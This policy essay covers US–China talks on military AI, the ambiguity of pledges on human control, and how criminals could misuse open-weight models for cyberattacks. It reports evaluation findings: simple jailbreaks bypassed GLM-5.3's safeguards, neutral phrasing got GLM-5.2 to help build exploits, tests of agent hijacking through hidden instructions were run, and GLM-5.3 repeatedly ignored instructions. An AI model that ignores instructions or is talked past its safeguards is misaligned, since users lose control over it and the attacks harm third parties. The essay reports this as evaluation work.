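The United States is building autonomous weapons partly because of China. In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a program to acquire thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and presented it as a way to counter China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy promises that America will dominate in autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

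On 30 September 2026, days after the White House summit with Xi, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's 12th combatant command, at the same level as the one that runs American forces in the Pacific. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the new command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The US government would be unlikely to create a separate headquarters for these weapons if it expected an agreement to restrict them soon.

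China has similar ambitions but publishes less about them. Its 2019 defense white paper described "intelligent" warfare as the next stage of war. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, China showed uncrewed aircraft, boats and large underwater vehicles. A parade can't show how autonomous these machines are, because the same underwater vehicle could follow a fixed route, wait for orders or hunt for ships, depending on its software.

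Each side can point to the other's program to justify its own. Xiao Qian, who also replied to Sisson, calls this a security dilemma, in which each country's attempts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. She thinks the only way out is to rebuild basic trust, starting with technical discussions. That may be true in the long run, but it leaves open what the navies should do about the boats they already have.

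### The UN talks and the military AI summits

For more than ten years, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. In September 2026 they agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States and China must both have let it pass, although campaigners accused the United States and Russia of trying to weaken it.

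The review conference held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November ended without a mandate to start negotiating a binding treaty. Instead, a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that governments put off deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

JURIST attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The Guardian reports that diplomats mostly blamed Russian stalling and credited the American delegates with seeking a compromise. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also emphasizes Russia's role. But even with Russia's cooperation, the talks would probably not have produced a treaty mandate, because the United States wanted voluntary rules. Bot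 Mutiny mentions an American proposal to take five years to settle a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that governments can negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months.

China took the more popular position, joining Iran and many European countries in expressing support for a new protocol, or at least willingness to accept one. This was easy while Russia and the United States opposed it. The UN guidance that JURIST cites defines autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, which would cover far more weapons than China's five-trait definition. If Chinese diplomats accept a broad definition during the next two years of drafting, that will be better evidence of their intentions than their support in November.

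The two countries have also switched positions in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding. In December 2023 the United States voted for the assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, and China abstained. In November 2025 the United States voted against a similar one. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes how the discussion expanded from Geneva to New York in 2025. Even without US support, 163 states backed the latest resolution (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

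A separate series of summits, started by the Netherlands, covers military AI more generally, including software that advises commanders. Just Security lists meetings in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, with another planned for Nairobi in April 2027. The US and China both endorsed the first summit's call for responsible use. China declined to endorse the Seoul document, and neither country signed the A Coruña document.

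Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* suggests that the two refusals made other countries hesitate. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma". Every government might be safer if all accepted limits, but each fears accepting limits that an enemy will ignore. A deal between Washington and Beijing would include the rival that worries each of them most, but it would not remove that fear, since Russia could still refuse.

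### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The two countries have agreed on one sentence about military AI, which both published. On 16 November 2024, six months after officials met in Geneva, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The statement covers only the final decision. AI could still watch for missiles, estimate whether a warning is genuine, list possible targets and recommend a response. A president who accepted that recommendation would still formally be in control. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He would rather extend the commitment to other nuclear powers and add detailed procedures for assessing and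 controlling the risks.

A nuclear crisis could also begin with a conventional weapon. Sun points out that some missiles and bombers can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and that outsiders often cannot tell which they are carrying. If warning software mistook a conventional launch for a nuclear one, people would still make the final decision, but they would base it on a false alarm. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who also replied to Sisson, suggests adding a promise not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command and communications. This would address a danger that the Lima statement misses, but it would be awkward for intelligence agencies that want access to those networks.

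The statement arguably changed nothing, since neither government had said it wanted to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, but it gave officials in both countries an agreed sentence to quote. Xiao treats it as a precedent because the two governments agreed on something important despite distrusting each other. It was the easiest case to agree on, though, because nobody gains much by letting a machine decide to start a nuclear war, while a navy may gain a good deal by letting an autonomous boat fire ten seconds sooner.

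### What Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in Shenzhen

The newer understanding would also cover conventional war, but its content depends on Bessent's description. According to Lawder and Chiacu, he said the two presidents had agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later in the interview said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

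No published Chinese text confirms this, and the account Xiong carried does not mention armed forces. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the commitment. The US delegation in Geneva gave Bessent's version some support when it said, according to the Guardian, that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that week. But the delegation represents the same government as Bessent, and "discussed" is weaker than "agreed".

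Bessent may have described a general exchange as an agreement. Or Beijing may think Xi's phrase about human control already covers the point. The second explanation is plausible because the idea fits what China has said at the UN. But until Beijing publishes something, the United States cannot hold it to Bessent's wording. The action plan that the two sides agreed to draw up for the relationship would be an obvious place for shared wording.

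Even if China confirmed every word, the word "involved" would exclude very little. It would cover the officer supervising the invented Chinese boat, the commanders who allowed it to shoot, and perhaps the engineers who wrote its software. It would also cover an officer who approves a target every 3.6 seconds. Sun warns that in many systems humans provide only formal approval or symbolic oversight, with little real chance to intervene. He wants control that a government can demonstrate, and he would require human approval or supervision whenever a system identifies targets for lethal attacks. The invented boat would meet that standard because an officer supervised it, so the standard would also have to specify how much time the supervisor gets.

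The word "major" excludes much more from the promise. An invasion of Taiwan would be major, but no government is likely to let software start one. A few seconds of machine-gun fire between two small boats is not major when it happens, though it may escalate into something major by the next morning. If "launched" applies only to the start of an operation, the promise is narrower still, because a commander could send out 500 drones and let them choose every target after that.

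Bessent's first sentence, about "any" military decision, would cover the encounter, while the other two probably would not. The ambiguity matters because no official has published a text that settles which version applies, though Bessent was speaking on television and it would be unfair to read his remarks like a treaty.

Kahl has proposed a pledge that suits the encounter better. It would require a person to authorize any use of weapons, including by AI-enabled platforms, during peacetime contacts between American and Chinese forces, such as ships following each other. Under this rule, the Chinese gun would not have fired unless the officer approved. Navies could object that an enemy might jam the radio link and then attack while the boats cannot receive permission to fire. That objection is strong in wartime, but in peacetime the rule would lead only to the occasional loss of a boat, which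 is a small harm compared with a war over a radar echo.

### Whether either side could check

Neither government could confirm by looking at a boat that a person controls its gun. According to Kahl, military and civilian networks often contain the same AI software, and it is extremely hard to tell which military machines use AI. Two boats may look identical in a satellite picture even if only one needs a person's approval to fire, and a software update could remove that requirement overnight.

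Inspectors could learn more from the code and the records of past missions, but neither navy is likely to hand them over because they would reveal how to deceive the sensors or break the radio link. Kahl notes that the openness needed to check such agreements can create vulnerabilities and fears of spying. Even with the records, inspectors might not be able to tell whether an officer who pressed a button understood what was on the screen.

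Kahl's more modest ideas avoid some of these problems. The two militaries could notify each other of exercises with drone swarms and exchange safety lessons afterwards. They could describe how they test AI before putting it into weapons, without sharing code, and agree on a standard way to communicate when a machine causes unintended harm. These steps would give each side a better idea of what normal behavior looks like, making a malfunction easier to recognize, but they would not prove that either country keeps a promise about human control.

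Promises about visible behavior would be easier to verify than promises about who makes a decision. The two navies already have rules from 2014 for safe encounters at sea, but these were written for captains who can talk to each other by radio. The navies could add a minimum distance between uncrewed vessels, which ordinary radar can measure. At the speed in the invented encounter, two kilometers would give the officer about a minute before a collision, and nine kilometers would give five minutes. Nine kilometers may be impractical in crowded waters, and navies want their boats close when the boats follow each other to collect intelligence. Even two kilometers would give the officer time to call someone before the gun had to fire.

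## How non-state attackers could use open models

Promises that the United States and China make to each other do not bind ransomware gangs, and no developer can cut off a gang that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. Since late August 2026, anyone has been able to download a model that can turn software flaws into working attacks with little human help. Few criminal attacks using open models have been confirmed so far, though such attacks are unusually hard to detect.

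### What changes when the weights are public

A gang that wants a closed model's help to hack a hospital has to open an account and pay, which gives the developer a payment record and a copy of every request. Filters may block the most obvious requests. If others get through, the developer's staff can notice the pattern, close the account, warn the hospital and improve the filters. In a serious case, the developer can withdraw the model from everybody.

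All of this depends on requests passing through the developer's computers. A gang that has downloaded an open-weight model has no account for the developer to close, the developer can't see its requests, and nobody can recall its copy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute, calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

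The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. People with the weights can often undo that training easily, but they may not need to. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested GLM-5.3, the successor to the Z.ai model that Hugging Face used in July. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and so has an interest in that comparison. But government testers also found that safeguards did not stop Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, from attempting cyberattacks during their tests (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

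Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai's protections for GLM-5.3 included a screen for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with a downloaded copy, so whoever runs the copy decides whether to add the screening and monitoring.

Many people use open models through hosting companies, which could watch for misuse much as a developer does. But several hosts may offer the same model, so a customer banned by one can try another. In his Brookings essay, Kyle Chan calls this kind of search for the least restrictive system "safety arbitrage".

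### What an attacker still lacks

A large open model needs more computing power than most people have at home. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. This would stop a teenager with a laptop, but probably not a gang that can rent machines. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, compared with about $85 for a closed Claude model. The hardware needed for a given level of capability also shrinks over time. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a home graphics card trail the best models by a year or less.

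Access to the target is harder to get. In AISI's simulated attacks, the model starts with a foothold inside the network, no one defends it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. A real gang must break in, avoid notice, and turn what it steals into money without getting arrested. A model that is good at programming can do little to help with that last step.

The gang also needs someone who can tell when the model is wrong. The testing company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). An agent that ignores instructions is risky for criminals too, because it may attack the wrong company or attract the police.

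### Mythos and the banks

Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April 2026, along with a plan to let selected organizations use it for defense. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes thousands of serious flaws Mythos had found in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human steering, and for many it also wrote an exploit, a working way to use the flaw.

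A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the widely used video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the affected line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several small flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

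Anthropic withheld the model because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous uses, and because it expected other developers to reach the same ability soon. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. They were supposed to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Fasano and colleagues report that they had found more than 10,000 flaws by late September.

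JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners. Singer (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Treasury Secretary Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks at scale and urged the industry to prepare. Banks run much of the same software, so a single unknown flaw could expose hundreds of them on the same day. An attacker could do serious damage without stealing anything, because customers who can't reach their money for a few days may try to withdraw all of it when access returns.

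Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cybersecurity tests. But Britain's AISI had independently found Mythos to be a step up from earlier models, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and it later counted GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps it had seen. If two companies reached this level in the same month, Mythos was less exceptional than the announcement suggested, but others were also likely to catch up sooner.

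### How long the head start lasted

If open models trail closed ones by a fairly steady interval, adding that interval to 7 April gives a rough date for a downloadable equivalent of Mythos. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for the leading open models of mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for those of 2025. Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?* estimates eight to ten months for general ability, using private test questions that developers cannot train on.

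| Source of the estimate | Ability measured | Lag in months | Expected open equivalent of Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, models of mid-2026 | Cyberattack skill | 4–7 | August to November 2026 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skill | 6–7 | October to November 2026 |
| AISI, models of 2025 | Cyberattack skill | 6–10 | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability | 8–10 | December 2026 to February 2027 |

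The first serious candidate arrived near the early end of this range. On 14 August, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That puts the release at about 28 August, 143 days after the Mythos announcement. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos, was good at building complete exploits on its own.

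Whether GLM-5.3 equals Mythos depends on the test. On Epoch AI's index of cyberattack skill, it matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from late August, that was January or February, before Mythos existed. Irregular had it attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but behind the leading closed ones.

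The open models released earlier in the summer were clearly weaker. British and American testers had several models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June, averaged 11 steps. Kimi K3, whose weights were released in the following weeks, averaged 17 and finished the task once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test, Kimi K3 failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models succeeded in 20 on average.

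I think open models had roughly caught up with Mythos at building exploits by the end of August, but not at completing a long attack. By 6 October Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to vetted security teams. If open models lag by four to seven months, an open equivalent would appear between February and May 2027. AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos made.

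The head start helps only if repairs reach people's computers before attackers can use the flaws. Epoch AI found that Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix a few days before they send the update to users, and during that time the fix helps attackers find the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

### What the count of exploited flaws shows

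The security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 recorded security flaws by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and attackers had exploited about 1.4 percent of them, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase in discoveries to AI.

The steady share implies that the number of exploited flaws also more than doubled. At 1.4 percent, 100,000 recorded flaws include 1,400 exploited ones. The 2025 total was below 50,000, so the same share means fewer than 700 were exploited that year. If attackers had already been working at full capacity, the share should have fallen as the number of flaws grew. AI may have made attackers faster too, or they may always have had time to exploit more good flaws than were available.

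These figures do not separate criminals from states, or attacks that involved AI from attacks that didn't. They also count flaws rather than victims, so a flaw that one spy used once counts the same as one used to steal data from a thousand company databases. Attackers may still exploit some of this year's flaws next year, which would raise the share.

### Attacks with open and closed models

Two of the best-known cases of attackers using AI models come from Anthropic's investigations. Saxe cites these investigations in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* as a preview of what criminals could do with open models.

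| Case | Attacker | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion against at least 17 organizations, 2025 | A criminal | Claude (closed) |
| Espionage against about 30 organizations, 2025 | The Chinese state, according to Anthropic | Claude (closed) |
| LAMEHUG, malicious software sent to Ukrainian officials, 2025 | A group linked to Russian military intelligence | Alibaba's Qwen (open-weight) |
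| Truck explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel, January 2025 | One man, who had asked about explosives | ChatGPT (closed) |

The only open model in the table was used on behalf of a state, while the criminal and the man in Las Vegas both used closed ones. One explanation is that closed models were better and easier to use, especially in 2025. But Anthropic discovered the two Claude cases by looking at its own customers' activity. If the same criminal had run GLM-5.3 on rented machines, the victims would have noticed the break-in, but probably nobody would have detected the model's role in it. So the small number of known cases involving open models is only weak evidence that criminals avoid them.

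In the Ukrainian case, Russian hackers used a Chinese model, so the model's origin did not identify the attacker. Likewise, traces of GLM-5.3 found after an attack on an American bank would not be a good reason to blame Beijing, though some politicians in Washington would surely do so. Chan also warns that a non-state group could disguise an attack as another country's work. He suggests a US–China communication channel for clearing up such cases.

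### Biological weapons

Chan considers biological weapons a particularly worrying form of misuse because an engineered disease could spread worldwide. An attacker could use a model for explanations and planning, but would still need materials, a laboratory and practical skill. Qi Haotian, who replied to Chan in the Brookings collection, thinks the danger is greatest where AI help is combined with poor laboratory oversight and easy access to materials across borders.

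The best direct evidence on how much models help novices is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks resembling parts of the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models and others only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

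The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their data were also consistent with no benefit. So few people finished the sequence that the trial could have missed a real effect.

The trial's result is also getting old. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, open models have trailed closed ones by about four months in general ability. If that still holds, a model that anyone can download today is roughly a year ahead of those in the trial. It may also refuse fewer questions. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison.

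Some protections work whatever model a person uses. For example, Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings favors screening people who want access to advanced tools for making genetic material. A company can refuse a suspicious order without knowing whether the customer got the idea from Claude, GLM-5.3 or a textbook.

### Whether open models add much to existing tools

Criminals were already carrying out successful attacks before AI, using leaked passwords, fake emails and free collections of attack code. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also relied partly on login details that somebody had left online. A skeptic can reasonably ask what an open model adds.

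Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, made the boldest version of this argument in October. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. When he wrote this, GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected incidents to accelerate, but he did not expect a new kind of disaster.

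A series of announcements then revealed critical flaws in widely used software, including two in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. Some called it "Black October". Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admits to being nervous about it. He points out that even the Firefox attack is only one step, because a criminal must still set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. What has happened since the PHP flaws were announced supports his view so far. SC Media UK reported on 26 October that attackers had broken into decoy servers but that mass attacks had not followed.

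Some of the most prominent warnings about open models come from companies that sell closed ones. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a warning three days after Z.ai's announcement, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The same article mentions early tests suggesting that the threat may have been smaller than the warnings implied.

Saxe replies to skeptics that AI could change criminal hacking more by helping with many ordinary tasks than by providing one spectacular new ability, because no single task holds back most of this hacking. With a private model and no safeguards, one person could supervise several teams of agents as they broke into networks and spread through them. A gang that runs 20 break-ins at once can do far more damage than before, even if it uses only existing techniques.

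Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face's Clement Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the research group SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can.

I find Saxe and Papadatos more convincing about small organizations, and Lambert more convincing about large ones. JPMorganChase had Mythos for almost five months before GLM-5.3 became available to everyone. A small hospital with old software and one overworked technician had no such model during that time, and it still has to wait for others to write patches and then find a night to install them.

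## What Washington and Beijing want done about open models

American and Chinese officials both worry about criminals using AI against banks and power grids, but a limit on publishing model weights would mainly affect Chinese companies. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach this level. Moonshot published its weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out.

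American companies publish open models too. Meta helped make open-weight language models popular when it released Llama in 2023, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model that it presents as an American alternative to Chinese ones. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 percent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The article also puts Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead on two coding tests.

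A rule against publishing models that hack as well as Mythos 5 would therefore hurt Moonshot. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep such models closed, so they would lose nothing and might win back some customers. Beijing would give up far more than Washington to reduce a risk that both face.

US domestic policy makes such a request even harder. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the United States does not restrict its own open models, and that the Trump administration credited them with "geostrategic value" in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. They advise American officials not to use the talks to press China on open models, because Beijing would see this as a disguised attempt to hold back Chinese companies.

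### Washington's complaints

At least one serious case supports Bessent's complaint about attackers using "dangerous" Chinese models. Within a few days in late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, cites public accounts that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. Companies normally use such tools to test their own defenses.

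The case fits the Journal's phrase "open-source tools" unusually well. It is less clear that the attack depended on open weights, because DeepSeek both publishes its models and sells access to them, and the attacker may have used the paid service.

American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In April 2026, the White House accused China of doing this on an industrial scale, and the House inquiry began a week later, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*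 (2026) reports that the agencies accused them of extracting billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) since 2024.

According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to Chinese companies using it to extract restricted abilities from American models. The House committee adds that major Chinese developers did this through fake accounts and networks that hid where the requests came from.

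The committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to the copying, though how much it contributed is uncertain. Frontier models learn from trillions of tokens, so a few billion could not supply their general knowledge. But a few billion tokens of a stronger model's worked solutions could help a great deal in later training, when a model learns to reason and use tools.

Copying also weakens the case for keeping models closed. A model trained on another's answers does not come with the filters and monitoring that surround the original. If Chinese companies can copy a closed model's abilities and publish the result, the American developer's precautions only delay unrestricted access to those abilities.

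The accusations make it harder to talk about attackers, though. Bessent said on 21 July that the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models had been built on American ones, according to Asia Times (2026). The same day, Reuters reported the plan for September talks. A Chinese official who hears both messages could reasonably suspect that when Washington raises concerns about criminals, it is partly worried about competitors.

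The House committee also worries about dependence on Chinese models. Its chairmen compare them to Huawei and ZTE telecom equipment, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked, until Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. They expect AI models to be harder to remove because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Slashdot, a technology news site, reports that the code editor Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, and that SpaceX is buying Cursor for $60 billion.

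### Proposed limits on using Chinese models

American companies may legally use Chinese models. Z.ai is on the US Entity List, but that does not stop anyone from downloading its model GLM-5.3. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says that over the summer Washington was considering further restrictions, and proposes a middle course between banning Chinese models and ignoring them. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the concerns and said that excellent open models "should be used".

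The House committee groups its recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, finding out which models are running where, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit copying, and setting lasting rules with allies. Washington could do all of this without Beijing's agreement.

Restrictions on American users might reduce dependence and keep hidden flaws out of important systems. They would do almost nothing about non-state attackers, since ransomware gangs would ignore them. An American alternative could even make that problem worse if the company published a model as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro, because criminals could download it just as easily.

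An aide told reporters that the committees did not want American companies and cyber defenders to have to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to Slashdot. But attackers can use the same open models as defenders.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The US government's testing center, CAISI, has published several evaluations of Chinese models. In the spring it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the best American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Its most detailed recent results are in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026). CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable overall as an American model from December and about as good at hacking as one from February.

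One test used 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs on web pages. For each flaw, the model received the vulnerable software and the fix, and had to build the most powerful attack it could. It earned points for each of 16 results, from crashing the software to making it run any code. In another test, the model tried to solve 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

| Model | Available points earned for attacks on Chrome flaws | Hacking puzzles solved |
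|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 32 percent on the Chrome test and GLM-5.2 at 24 percent, slightly more than in the earlier report. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. China's best open models had therefore improved noticeably over one summer.

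The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers used published tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that required it to build an attack and stated no malicious purpose. An attacker could therefore get help by describing the work neutrally. The published methods for hijacking an agent, such as hiding instructions in an email it reads, all failed against GLM-5.2.

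Some of CAISI's choices favor one side or the other. The center switched off the outer filters on the American models when measuring skill, so that refusals would not lower their scores, and switched them back on when measuring safeguards. It ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any protections that Z.ai adds to its paid service. This is the right way to study what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy, but a poor way to judge how carefully Z.ai runs its own service.

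The tests may also understate the danger, because CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place.

Chinese laboratories could check the hacking results themselves because both tests are public, but they could not repeat the safeguard tests because CAISI keeps those questions private.

### Why Beijing defends open release

China's government treats open models as industrial policy. According to the House committee, the State Council, China's cabinet, has issued a directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committee also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which roughly means making a technology easy to adopt and hard to leave.

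American chip controls make open release more attractive to Chinese laboratories, which are short of computing power and struggle to serve millions of foreign customers themselves. Once they publish a model, hosting companies abroad can run it on their own machines. Scientific American reports that limited computing power strengthens the Chinese preference for open weights but does not fully explain it. Washington has kept chip controls out of the talks, although they contribute to the open releases it complains about.

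China also presents open models as an offer to developing countries. According to Roytburg, in July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

An episode in June helped Beijing make this offer. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered it to restrict foreign access to Fable and Mythos. In response, Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public altogether. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable, but in mid-July it still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. A bank in Karachi that relied on Fable would have lost it overnight, while an open model on the bank's own computers would have kept working.

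Chinese institutions had even less access. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's program for finding and fixing software flaws with Mythos grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries but included none from China, and that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request to use the model. Beijing may see closed models less as protection against criminals than as powerful tools that only America and its friends can use.

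The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2025 warns that criminals can misuse open-source models and that flaws in these models can spread to products built on them. But the framework is guidance rather than law, and it does not tell companies to stop publishing weights.

Beijing's draft export controls might have more effect. On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay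 freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

Even under simplified licensing, a Chinese company may need permission before it uploads a new model's weights if publishing the model counts as exporting a listed technology. American companies need no such permission. Beijing would then have a way to stop open releases, although it defends them. Washington, which objects to them, would have no way to do so.

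Chinese officials could use such a license to check whether a model helps people build cyberattacks, or to keep a commercially valuable model in China. The House committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and notes that some new Chinese model licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Beijing's support for openness may weaken as Chinese companies find paying customers.

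For now, Chinese experts object mainly to restrictions from Washington. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange as security threats, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She is willing to discuss cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud and the protection of critical infrastructure, and she wants both countries to exchange methods for evaluating models and reporting incidents. Her objection leaves plenty to negotiate if the talks deal with attacks and do not treat a model as dangerous just because anyone can download it.

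### The defensive case for open models

On 23 September, Clement Delangue of Hugging Face based his case to the Security Council on the July break-in, when closed models refused to help his staff and an open Chinese model did. He said he worries less about powerful AI than about a few companies and countries controlling it.

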